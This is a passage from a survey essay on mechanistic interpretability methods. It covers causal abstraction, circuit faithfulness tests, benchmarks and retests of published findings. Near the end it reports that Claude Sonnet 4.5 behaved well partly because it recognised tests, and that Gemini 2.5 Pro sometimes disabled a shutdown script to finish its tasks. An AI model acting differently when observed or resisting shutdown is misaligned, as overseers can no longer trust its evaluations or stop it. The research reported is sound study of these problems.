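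As a remedy, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to the search when altered activations move away from natural ones. On the Alpaca price task, the penalty brought activations closer to their natural range without reducing accuracy. A second version, which penalises only departures along the directions that carry the variables, improved results on unfamiliar inputs in small synthetic tasks. They present the remedy as a first step because the basic penalty discourages harmless departures as much as harmful ones.

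### Maps that can fit any algorithm

DAS only rotates activations, but the definition of causal abstraction allows much more flexible alignment maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without a limit on the map, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that satisfies five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
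2. No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer, so no information about the input is lost.
3. At every layer, each possible output has at least one activation vector that would produce it.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

The adding network shows roughly why this works. By the second assumption, the activation vector for (1,2,3) differs from the vector for every other input. A flexible enough map can therefore identify the input, compute any variable in the researcher's algorithm from it, and store that variable in a separate coordinate. After a swap with (4,5,6), the map has to turn the mixed coordinates back into an activation vector. If the algorithm predicts 12, the map can output a vector from which the later layers produce 12, and the third assumption guarantees that one exists.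 The map itself has then carried out the algorithm's computation, and the test would succeed for a different algorithm too.

The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues show that the second almost surely holds for transformers before training, if one ignores rounding. The third can fail in theory, but in practice language models seem able to produce every output.

A proof that such a map exists doesn't show that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained reversible neural networks to serve as maps. They began with the equality task from the first DAS experiments. With rotations, IIA fell sharply in the third layer, as it had originally. With the flexible maps, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer gave evidence about where the network computes equality. IIA exceeded 80% even in a network with random weights.

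They also studied Pythia, a family of open language models, on the indirect object task. The high-level model had one variable, the order of the names. Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million weights, learned the task, but the flexible maps reached near-perfect IIA in untrained models of every size. The largest model began to learn the task about 3,000 steps into training, yet the most flexible map scored almost perfectly at every stage from the start. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task.

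The flexible maps didn't fit every algorithm in practice. When the hypothesis was that the equality network stores the first object until the last step, IIA stayed around 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues think their maps were too small for this algorithm, because the activations do seem to contain the object's identity.

One response is to restrict the map. Rotations approached a perfect score on the indirect object task only in the trained model, so they preserved the contrast that flexible maps erased. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) uses only linear maps for this reason and cites the theorem. But there is evidence that networks store some concepts non-linearly, and linear maps may miss them. An earlier debate about how flexible a probe should be remains unsettled, according to Sutter and colleagues. Linear maps can also mislead, since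 they can pick out the illusory direction in the three-neuron network.

The other response is to judge a map by how well it generalises. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as extreme overfitting, and their theorem doesn't guarantee that it could be learned from limited data. However, they measured IIA on prompts kept out of training, so testing on new prompts of the same kind is not a strong enough check. The Alpaca study's tests with other prices and wording were harder, and alignments found in an untrained network failed them. If an untrained network scores as well as the trained one, a high IIA is not evidence of what the trained network has learned.

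Because IIA uses only the high-level model's final answer, Muratore and Mathis replaced that model with a list of possible answers and a rule for which answer a swap should produce. On a shared benchmark, their method performed about as well as ordinary supervised alignment with the same amount of data and training. A researcher can get a good score without stating an algorithm, so the score alone can't support a proposed algorithm's internal details.

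### Sorting inputs by where a hypothesis holds

An average can also hide where a hypothesis fails. In *Bucketing the Good Apples* (May 2026), Li, Tan and colleagues, including Geiger, propose a way to locate these failures. They first discard inputs that the network gets wrong and choose an alignment with a middling IIA. They then link pairs of inputs by two-way swaps, as in the 2021 study of logical inference, and search for large groups in which at least 98% of pairs are linked. Finally, they train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to, which lets researchers test the grouping on inputs that played no part in the search.

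Their clearest example is a GPT-2 model that they trained to evaluate a logical formula:

answer = (*a* and *b*) or *c*

The model was right 99.7% of the time. At one location, DAS found an alignment for the final answer with an IIA of about 0.78. The inputs on which the alignment worked were mostly ones where "*a* and *b*" was false, so the answer was simply *c*. This suggested that the location held *c* rather than the answer. The IIA is close to the 0.81 or so expected from a location that holds only *c*, if *a*, *b* and *c* are independent and each is true half the time. Li and colleagues then applied the procedure to "*a* and *b*" and found an earlier location that tracked *a*. Starting with only the output, they recovered the steps the model uses to compute the formula and ruled out an equivalent formula it might have used.

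They also tested Gemma-2-2B-Instruct on prompts with ten statements, such as "John fills a cup with beer", and a question about one of them. The hypothesis was that the model retrieves the answer by the statement's position. Only 24% of pairs were linked, but the hypothesis worked well when the question concerned one of the first three statements or the last. A rule based on these positions selected inputs with an IIA of 90%, and a classifier using SAE features reached 98%. Other researchers had already found by hand that the hypothesis fails for statements in the middle, so the experiment confirms that the method can recover a known failure.

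The third experiment is harder to interpret. Li and colleagues looked for a subspace of Llama-3.1-8B that represents the language spoken in a city, and got an IIA of only 14.3% on new data. The procedure found groups made up mostly of English-speaking or Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98%. But swapping the language of one Spanish-speaking city for that of another shouldn't change the answer. A subspace with no effect would also pass, so the 98% is hardly evidence that this subspace represents language. The 2021 study avoided the problem by requiring at least one swap in each group to change the answer. Li and colleagues conclude that the subspace doesn't represent language in general and fails when the languages differ, and the low overall score supports this.

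The method still requires the researcher to choose the task and a first hypothesis. Most of the tested hypotheses had a single variable, and Li and colleagues warn that large groups with a high IIA may be hard to find when several variables interact.

### Testing the tests

Researchers rarely know the true explanation of a language model's behaviour, so they can't easily check whether a metric's result is correct. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) used ten simulated systems whose high-level explanations are known. Some had discrete states, others had continuous ones, and some changed over time. For each system, they wrote the correct alignment map by hand, then made false explanations by altering either the system or its high-level model. They tested whether more than thirty metrics could distinguish the true explanations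 from the false ones.

Metrics that compared only outputs, responses to inputs or the information in internal states were unreliable. Causal metrics did better, but only if they also included interventions on the parts of the system that the explanation left out. Leaving out a component implies that it doesn't matter, and swapping values in the remaining parts may never test this.

Méloux and colleagues built these checks into a new measure, the causal abstraction error. For an intervention *i* on the system *N*, it compares the translated result with that of the high-level model *H*:

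error(*i*) = *D*(τ(*N* after *i*), *H* after ω(*i*))

*D* is the distance between the two results, and τ and ω translate states and interventions, as in the consistency condition. The measure combines the errors from many sampled interventions, including interventions on omitted parts. It was correct in every test, and its value could stabilise with as few as 30 interventions.

The perfect record is less impressive because Méloux and colleagues designed the measure after seeing which features the successful metrics shared, and tested it on the same systems. They also supplied the correct maps, which removed the step at which DAS and flexible maps go wrong. A researcher who intervenes on parts the explanation omits must also choose what values to give them. In the three-neuron network, setting the dormant neuron to 1 changes the output by 2, even though the neuron is zero on every real input.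 A test that used such values would reject the correct explanation, that the third neuron alone carries *x*.

### Error bars for intervention scores

Even a well-chosen metric is usually an estimate from a sample of swaps. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, provides statistical guarantees for scores between 0 and 1, including IIA and the effects of patching. The researcher first states which inputs and interventions the score is supposed to cover. If the researcher fixes the number of tests *n* in advance, the true average lies within

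±√(ln(2/δ) / 2*n*)

of the measured one with probability at least 1 − δ. With 1,000 swaps and 95% confidence, this is about 4.3 percentage points, so a difference of two or three points between methods may mean nothing.

Researchers often check results as they come in and stop once they look good enough, which invalidates an ordinary confidence interval. Asiaee offers intervals that remain valid however often the researcher checks. The simplest version is much wider than an ordinary interval, at about 9.5 points after 1,000 swaps. In Asiaee's experiments, a version that adapts to the variation in the scores needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests to certify a result. Researchers can also concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail, if they give these less weight in the average.

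Asiaee applied the method to simplified versions of a network that reads handwritten digits, and to circuits for the indirect object task in GPT-2 Small. It certified some high scores, but showed that some apparent differences between methods had no statistical support. Scores also depended on the choice of interventions. Swapping each high-level variable with 10% probability is a much milder test than swapping each with 50% probability, so a score from one doesn't apply to the other.

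The method takes the high-level model and the alignment map as given, and its guarantee covers only the score under the stated conditions. With one of Sutter and colleagues' flexible maps, it could certify a near-perfect IIA for an untrained Pythia model that can't do the task.

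## Do explanations found by exploration survive retesting?

Explanations found by exploration have a mixed record. Later teams have usually reproduced the reported patterns, but many of the labels, circuit boundaries and general claims based on them have changed. Exploration caused some of these failures, for instance when researchers looked at only one kind of text. Others occurred because a wrong explanation could pass the final test, a problem that equally affects researchers who start with a hypothesis. Retests from before 2025 mostly concern BERT, GPT-2 and toy networks, and provide little evidence about newer methods such as attribution graphs.

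### Modular addition

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock, so with a modulus of 12, 10 + 3 = 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums with a modulus of 113. The network soon memorised the training sums but failed on the rest until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking.

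The activations turned out to rise and fall in regular waves as the input numbers increased. From this the researchers worked out an algorithm. The network places each number *a* on a circle at the angle *wa*, where *w* is a multiple of 2π/113. It then combines the two inputs with identities such as

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

and gives each possible answer *c* the score cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is highest for the right answer. The network does this with five values of *w* and adds up the scores.

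The final checks were unusually thorough. A sum of five such cosines explained 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the output made predictions much worse, while deleting everything except those five cut the network's loss by 70%. The researchers also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas, which raised the loss by only 3%.

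Nanda's 2024 reading list originally called this the "most (only?) truly rigorous" reverse engineering in the field. After a commenter replied that other work was comparably rigorous, Nanda changed the wording to "one of the most". Nanda did not withdraw any of the results.

One of the commenter's examples was a paper that had complicated the finding. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks with a modulus of 59. They named the algorithm above the Clock, and found that a network with constant attention weights used a different one, the Pizza. Instead of adding the two angles, a Pizza network averages the two points on the circle and works out the answer from where the average lies. The two algorithms give answer *c* different scores:

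Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| · cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The extra factor makes a Pizza network less able to distinguish between possible answers when the inputs are nearly opposite each other on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 average to the centre of the circle, and so do 2 and 8, although their sums differ. Using several circles compensates for this, because different pairs are opposite on each one. In the constant-attention network, a single circle gave the right answer for 33% of sums, while three circles together gave it for 91%.

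When Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle in that network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the output scores. The Clock formula still explained about 75%, so a fairly good fit can come from the wrong algorithm. A network with ordinary attention, like the one in the original study, behaved like a Clock. Only 34% of the team's one-layer networks arranged the numbers in clean circles, and the team left the others for future study.

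Two papers from 2025 dispute the contrast between Clock and Pizza. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that both are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm, in which each neuron narrows the answer down to a group of candidates and neurons with different frequencies combine to leave only one. Similarly, in number theory, a number below 91 must be 10 if it leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13.

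Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues then compared 703 networks of four designs in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025). They found that the inputs to the neurons form nearly the same flat disc in supposed Clock networks as in Pizza networks, including two trained networks that Zhong's team had published. They concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in training. The two 2025 papers share five authors, so they are not independent checks on each other.

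If they are right, the original study was wrong about how the network combines the two numbers, but not about the circles or the final scores. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) cites seven studies that found circular structure and calls it a robust regularity. Barez and colleagues, in their November 2026 survey, still describe the original analysis as recovering the learned algorithm. They also report that a theory of grokking as competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one correctly predicted new effects. One of these is "ungrokking", in which a network that had learned to generalise goes back to memorising.

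A follow-up that Nanda co-wrote made a broader claim, which later failed. It proposed that a generalised version of the algorithm also explains how networks learn related tasks, such as combining two reorderings of a list. McCracken and colleagues recount that another team examined networks trained on reorderings under identical conditions and found a different mechanism.

Exploration found real structure here. The final checks compared the Clock with the network's behaviour but not with the Pizza, because nobody had yet described the Pizza, and starting with a hypothesis would not have solved that problem.

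### Neuron labels that changed with the data (2021)

A common way to label a neuron is to read the texts that activate it most. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tried this on BERT's final layer. Among questions from Quora, neuron 221 responded most strongly to those about the meaning of songs. On Wikipedia passages from a question-answering data set, its top sentences described historical events and began with dates. On novels, they described someone taking out an object such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Any one of these data sets alone would have suggested a clear but misleading label.

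The researchers then collected about 625,000 sentences from four sources. For each neuron or direction, two people looked at the ten sentences from one source that activated it most, without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or random.

| What the ten sentences had in common | Sets examined | Both people saw a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| They most activated a particular neuron | 25 | 80% |
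| They most activated a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Nothing (chosen at random) | 29 | 14% |

Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four sources. Random directions looked as meaningful as neurons, so a clear pattern is poor evidence that a neuron has a special role. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this partly by how BERT arranges sentences. Sentences from the same source or with similar meanings lie close together, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble each other.

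This is an error of exploration. The patterns were real, but the researchers had searched a narrow sample of language and drew too broad a conclusion from it. They caught the mistake themselves by repeating the search on other data, the kind of check that Nanda's guides now recommend. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) tried to avoid the problem by studying neurons that predict a particular next word and using prompts from at least two kinds of text. It acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reaches its maximum in only one kind of text.

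### Retesting published circuits (2024)

A circuit's faithfulness score depends on how researchers switch off the rest of the network. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same procedure. The paper then rescored the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 Small, which had originally reproduced 87% of the model's preference for the right name.

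Small changes to the test procedure changed the score a lot. Cutting individual connections instead of switching off whole attention heads raised it substantially. When the researchers cut connections only at the word positions that the circuit specifies, the median score was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. This is worrying because that procedure most closely matches the original hypothesis. Some other combinations of settings gave scores below zero, meaning that the circuit favoured the wrong name.

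The score even depends on whether results are averaged across prompts before or after dividing. Suppose the full model scores the right name 4 points above the wrong one on one prompt and 1 point above it on another, while the circuit's margins are 3 and 2. Averaging the margins before dividing gives a score of 100%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. The original study averaged first, and the other order gives its circuit substantially higher scores. Scores also varied widely between prompts, so the circuit could match the model on average while failing to match it on many individual sentences.

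In some cases, the correct test procedure depends on how the task is defined. The retest paper also covers a tiny transformer that a compiler built from a known program. One of its connections carries only the positions of the letters, which are the same for every input. Replacing that connection's activation with one from another input changes nothing, so the connection seems unnecessary. Setting the activation to zero, however, removes the position information and breaks the program. Whether the connection belongs in the circuit therefore depends on whether keeping track of positions is part of the task.

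Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, kept the original procedures and applied three strict statistical tests to six circuits. In the equivalence test, the circuit and the full model should each score higher on roughly half the prompts. In the independence test, the network without the circuit should give scores unrelated to the full model's. In the minimality test, every connection in the circuit should matter more than connections added at random.

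| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits compiled from known programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (continuing a repeated sequence) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring (naming the next variable in code documentation) | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than (choosing a later year) | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The researchers could remove about 20% of the indirect object circuit's connections, and about half of the greater-than circuit's, with little effect on faithfulness. But both circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections.

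Some of the failures are due more to the tests than to the circuits. A circuit that scored slightly below the model on every prompt would fail the equivalence test, however small the gap. The minimality test removes one connection at a time, so a backup component can appear unnecessary. Wang and colleagues had checked whether each part of the indirect object circuit mattered once suitable other parts were removed, which is a fairer test of backups. The extra connections in the greater-than circuit are harder to attribute to flaws in the tests.

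The 2024 results therefore suggest that the main problem was weak final checks. They show that one faithfulness score cannot establish which components belong in a circuit, but not that the researchers misunderstood what the main attention heads do.

### Automated searches that give different circuits (2025)

Automating the search removes most of the human judgement, but it doesn't make the results stable. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) studied searches that score each connection by attribution patching or a variant and keep the highest-scoring connections. They used three tasks (indirect objects, greater-than, and matching verbs to singular or plural subjects) on GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B.

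For each setting they made 100 new data sets by drawing prompts at random from the original one, with repeats allowed, and ran the whole search on each. This technique, called the bootstrap, shows how much a result depends on the particular examples a researcher happened to use. They compared the resulting circuits by the share of connections they had in common:

overlap = connections in both circuits / connections in either circuit

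Two circuits of 100 connections each that share 50 have an overlap of 50/150, or one-third. The researchers also reworded prompts, drew fresh data, and varied the replacement activations and how they combined scores across prompts.

Méloux and colleagues found that nearly all of these changes could produce very different circuits, and that no method was consistently more stable. They traced part of this instability to the measurements. In GPT-2 Small, they calculated the exact effect of every connection on each indirect object prompt, and the effects varied greatly from prompt to prompt. The faster estimates added further errors, and the step that decides which connections to keep could turn small differences in score into large differences between circuits.

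An unstable circuit may still be correct. A connection might matter for only some prompts, or two connections might do the same job, so different samples could favour different ones. But a researcher who runs the search once sees only one of the possible circuits and can easily mistake it for the only one. The study recommends repeating the search on resampled data and reporting how much the circuits overlap. Starting with a hypothesis might lead a researcher to test a few named components instead of searching thousands of connections, but it would not remove this variation.

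### Sparse autoencoder features that depend on size (2025)

SAEs were supposed to provide better units for exploration than neurons or attention heads, but their features depend on the size of SAE the researcher chooses. Lin and Liu describe experiments by Patrick Leask and colleagues, who trained SAEs of different sizes on the same model. About a third of the features in a larger SAE were missing from a smaller one, and features from the larger SAE often broke down into combinations of features from the smaller one. This is good evidence against treating any one SAE's features as a complete list of the model's basic concepts. Lin and Liu's inference that the choice of features may be arbitrary goes too far, since most of the larger SAE's features were not new.

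### Many explanations for one small network

All these retests started with a particular explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) instead asked whether the field's own criteria guarantee a single explanation of a network's behaviour. This is a question of identifiability, the statistical term for whether the evidence can single out one answer.

They studied small networks, including some that compute XOR, a logical function that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. There is more than one way to compute XOR:

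(*x* or *y*) and not (*x* and *y*)

(*x* and not *y*) or (*y* and not *x*)

The researchers tested both of the field's workflows: finding a circuit and then interpreting it, and choosing an algorithm and then locating it in the network. Both produced many incompatible explanations that met the field's criteria. The task, XOR, has only four possible inputs, so after testing all four, a researcher can't rule out any more of these explanations by collecting more data from it.

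Some of these explanations may differ only in how people describe them. If a researcher relabels a neuron's "true" state as "false", an AND gate becomes a NAND gate, but the predictions about the network stay the same. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) defines two interpretations as equivalent if all their possible implementations are equivalent. The question of equivalence also arises for Clock and Pizza, which look different at one level of detail and alike at another.

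Relabelling doesn't account for explanations that place the computation in different neurons. One pragmatic response is that an explanation need not be unique if it helps people predict or control the network. Another is to adopt stricter criteria, or to require that an explanation pass several different kinds of test. *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* describes the same problem in steering. It proves that, under realistic conditions, researchers cannot determine a unique steering direction from a model's behaviour. It also proves that extra assumptions, such as sparsity or consistent results across several environments, can make the direction identifiable.

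Whether an explanation needs to be unique depends on how it will be used. A developer can steer a model towards a more polite tone with any one direction that works reliably, but removing a dangerous ability by deleting its circuit requires knowing whether another circuit could take over, as the backup heads did in GPT-2 Small. Researchers who claim to have found *the* mechanism also need evidence against the alternatives.

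In the XOR experiment, the workflow that began with an algorithm also failed to give a unique answer, so the experiment gives little reason to blame exploration for that problem. That workflow can do even worse when researchers allow very flexible alignment maps, which can fit almost any algorithm to a network. Writing the hypothesis down first makes it clear what a test is supposed to show, but it doesn't make the test strong enough to exclude the other hypotheses.

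## Where have the two approaches come together, and where do they still differ?

The two communities now share most of their experimental tools, some benchmarks and a number of researchers. They have moved closest together in how they test methods. Researchers had usually compared new methods with old ones on measures picked for a single paper, so it was hard to tell whether the field was improving. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) scores both circuits and causal variables. Mueller and colleagues thank both Nanda and Potts for early feedback.

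### Scoring circuits

MIB's circuit track and causal variable track share four tasks. Two of them, predicting an indirect object and two-digit arithmetic, were already widely studied. The researchers chose the other two, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects and about school science, because few people had studied them. The models range from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. Every prompt comes with fixed source inputs, and final scores use prompts that competitors never see.

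In the circuit track, researchers submit circuits of several sizes. Let *m* measure how strongly the model prefers the right answer over the source input's answer. For a circuit *C*, the full network *N* and a network ∅ with every component switched off, faithfulness is

*f*(*C*) = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*N*) − *m*(∅))

A value of 1 means that the circuit's preference is as strong as the full network's. Mueller and colleagues compute *f* at sizes from 0.1% of the network's connections upwards. With *C*_k as the circuit containing a share *k* of the connections, they then combine the results in two ways:

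performance ratio = ∫ *f*(*C*_k) d*k*

distance from the model = ∫ |1 − *f*(*C*_k)| d*k*

A circuit with *f* = 1.5 improves the performance ratio but worsens the distance, because its output favours the right answer more strongly than the model's does. The performance ratio is useful for finding the components that help with a task, and the distance for explaining everything the model does, including its mistakes. Earlier studies often used the word "faithfulness" for both aims.

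The best method overall was a refinement of attribution patching, Nanda's gradient-based approximation to patching every connection separately. The refinement, which Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov had published at a workshop in 2024, takes several gradient steps instead of one. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2, its distance was 0.03, against 0.75 for random circuits. Exact patching scored 0.02 there but a poor 0.49 on a small Qwen model. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran exact patching, which is slow, on too few examples, and that testing connections one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together.

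In a model trained to contain a known circuit, the best method ranked a true connection above a false one about 81% of the time. A circuit found in an ordinary model therefore probably includes some false connections or misses some true ones, even if its faithfulness score is high.

### Scoring causal variables

The causal variable track uses interchange interventions. Researchers submit a location in the network and a way of reading a variable from the activations there. For addition, the high-level model has a variable for carrying the one. If the base input is 17 + 25 and the source input is 30 + 47, the intervention replaces "carry" with "don't carry", so the answer should change from 42 to 32. This track also has a fifth task, about facts such as which continent a city is on.

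The table gives interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) for the model Gemma-2 2B as a percentage, averaged over layers.

| What the researchers swapped | Position of the right answer, science | Position of the right answer, colours | City's continent | Carry in addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions from distributed alignment search (DAS) | 76 | 77 | 75 | 31 |
| Selected neurons | 63 | 63 | 66 | 33 |
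| Selected SAE features | 54 | 51 | 64 | 32 |
| The whole vector | 43 | 44 | 48 | 29 |

DAS had an advantage because it was the only method that built its directions from the high-level model's predictions. The comparison between neurons and features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) is fairer, because Mueller and colleagues used the same procedure to select both. The SAE features were generally no better than neurons and often worse.

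This doesn't settle the dispute over whether neurons are readable. Mueller and colleagues call any single coordinate of an activation vector a neuron, and here most of those vectors were the running sum between layers, whereas Cammarata's claims are about the units inside a network's specialised blocks. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) provides better evidence about those units. The neurons Shone and Dunlap picked steered models about as well as trained methods did. These neurons also detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

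No method convincingly found the carry variable from the addition algorithm taught in schools. Results were at chance on Gemma-2 and only slightly better on Llama 3.1. The models may not carry the one, or they may store the carry in a form that none of the methods could read.

Mueller and colleagues also gave part of the indirect object circuit the formal model it had lacked. The benchmark's high-level model has one variable for the repeated name and one for its position, the two signals in the S-inhibition heads, and a formula that predicts how far the right name leads. When Mueller and colleagues assigned whole heads to variables, the best fit put position in three of the four heads and the name in the fourth. Directions found inside the heads with DAS fitted better, reducing the squared error from 2.45 to 2.20 for position and from 2.82 to 2.08 for the name.

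### The BlackboxNLP competition

The 2025 BlackboxNLP workshop ran a competition on the benchmark (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*). Three teams entered eight circuit methods, but only one team entered the causal variable track, with two methods.

One circuit team averaged the scores that four search methods gave to each connection. On indirect objects in GPT-2, this raised the performance ratio to 2.43, from 1.85 for the benchmark's best all-round method. Another team, which included Arad and Belinkov, repeated the search on resampled data and dropped connections whose effect kept changing sign, which is close to the check that Méloux and colleagues recommend for unstable circuits. This method matched or nearly matched the best baselines in most settings, but on colour questions in Llama 3.1 its distance from the model was 0.45, compared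 with 0.14 for the all-round method. Arad and colleagues found that no method was clearly best.

The causal variable team added non-linear steps to the training of DAS, and average IIA for a city's country in Llama 3.1 rose from 58% to 70%. Arad and colleagues welcome the gain but ask for more controls, citing Sutter and colleagues' work on flexible maps. The leaderboard score doesn't include these controls.

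### Exploring first, then testing a stated model

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), including Bau, Belinkov and Geiger, followed the order of work used in circuits research and finished with a causal abstraction test. They wrote short stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, and asked a language model what one character believes a container holds. If the characters can't see each other's actions, the right answer about the other character's container is "unknown". The main experiments used a Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights and 80 stories whose questions it answered correctly.

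Prakash and colleagues began by tracing where information goes. In one experiment, the base story didn't mention the character in the question, so the model answered "unknown", but the source story did mention that character. They patched activations one position and one layer at a time, and looked for places where the answer changed to a drink. Information about the character and the container reached the last position of the prompt first, and information about the drink replaced it in later layers. These patches showed where information was, but not what form it took.

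Prakash and colleagues then wrote a high-level model in which each character, container and drink gets a label for whether it came first or second in the story. The model stores the labels of a character and a container with their drink. When the question names a character and a container, their labels serve as a pointer that retrieves the label of the matching drink. That label then serves as a pointer to the drink's name. They call each retrieval a lookback.

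The most telling test concerns the second retrieval. In the base story, the first drink is beer and the second, coffee, is the right answer. The source story reverses the order of the characters and uses new drinks, so its right answer, tea, is the first drink. The researchers replaced the activation at the last position.

| What the activation holds | Predicted answer | Layers that gave this answer |
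|---|---|---|
| A pointer to the first drink | Beer | 34 to 52 |
| The name of the drink | Tea | After 56 |

"Beer" is the wrong answer in both stories, so an activation holding either story's finished answer could not have produced it. The result also fits the tracing, in which the drink itself reached the last position late.

Other swaps located the labels of characters and containers in layers 20 to 34, and the copies stored with the drinks in layers 33 to 38. The high-level model predicted that an ordinary swap of the character and container labels would not change the answer, because it would alter the pointer and the stored labels together. The answer flipped only when the researchers held the drinks' activations fixed.

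A second set of stories stated whether one character could watch the other. Patching that sentence changed the answer in layers 10 to 23, and patching the question changed it after layer 31. Between those ranges, neither patch changed the answer. Prakash and colleagues proposed that the model was matching a pointer in the question with a label in the sentence, so that replacing only one of them broke the match. When they patched both, the answer changed from layer 10 onwards. This is weaker evidence than the "beer" result, because patching both would also work if the model were copying information from one place to the other over several layers.

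The stories are also very simple. With two characters, a label for order has only two values, and the researchers say they can't determine exactly what the model retrieves when one character watches another. They found the main mechanism in other stories and in two more models. But retrieval by position may not extend to longer texts, since Li and colleagues found that, in a much smaller model, it mostly failed in the middle of a list.

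### Shared authors, money and tools

The agenda papers have mixed authorship too. Lindsey and Joshua Batson of Anthropic, Nanda and Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind, and the academics Bau and Geiger all co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), which appeared in the peer-reviewed journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research in September 2025. Geiger and Nanda also helped organise a 2024 workshop on mechanistic interpretability at ICML, a large machine learning conference. Potts's essay for the Goodfire and Anthropic meeting is another example of contact between the two approaches.

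Funding also connects the two approaches. Open Philanthropy, which funds work on AI risk, supported both MIB and the belief-tracking study, and one of the MIB researchers had a grant from OpenAI's programme on aligning superhuman AI. Tools have also moved between the two communities, in the opposite direction from the one at issue in the critics' 2023 complaint. Hanna and colleagues presented circuit-tracer, their library for Anthropic's attribution graphs, at BlackboxNLP, so researchers who read only NLP proceedings would still come across it.

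The two approaches are in closer contact than in 2023, though unevenly. MIB's long author list is almost entirely academic, and nobody on it gives Anthropic or Google DeepMind as an affiliation.

### The turn towards usefulness

On 1 December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it no longer aimed to completely reverse engineer networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) advise researchers to start with a goal that matters for the safety of very capable AI, which they call a North Star. Researchers should then choose a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that should track progress towards the goal. They should try the simplest methods first, including prompting and reading the model's written reasoning, and turn to complicated ones only if those fail.

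Their main example comes from Anthropic, and Nanda also used it to open the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. In Anthropic's usual tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to zero, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in its activations associated with that recognition. When they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. They did this without a full account of how the model detects a test.

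In the DeepMind team's example, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read its reasoning and concluded that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. They answered the question by intervening on the input, without examining the activations.

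The team also thinks it lost time on SAEs in 2024. It improved the trade-off between how sparse the features were and how well they reconstructed activations, but could not tell how useful the improvement was. It learned more from practical tests. The researchers had expected classifiers built on SAE features to generalise better to new kinds of data, but mostly they did not. SAEs remained useful for discovering things nobody was looking for. Academic researchers were reaching similar conclusions about simple baselines. Mueller and colleagues point out that SAEs also did poorly against simple steering methods on AxBench, an earlier benchmark. Academics held their own workshop on "actionable" interpretability at ICML in July 2025.

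### Can a method pass the proxy and explain nothing?

Nanda and colleagues themselves raise the worry that a method in this programme can succeed on a proxy task for reasons unrelated to understanding. A lie detector that only responds to a model writing "I should lie now" might score perfectly on a benchmark but fail on a model that deceives strategically.

Developers judge methods for removing dangerous knowledge from a model partly by whether the model scores worse on questions about it. Most of the methods that Shone and Dunlap tested lower the score but appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A team that looked only at the score would have counted these methods as successes. Examining the neurons helped show how the hiding works.

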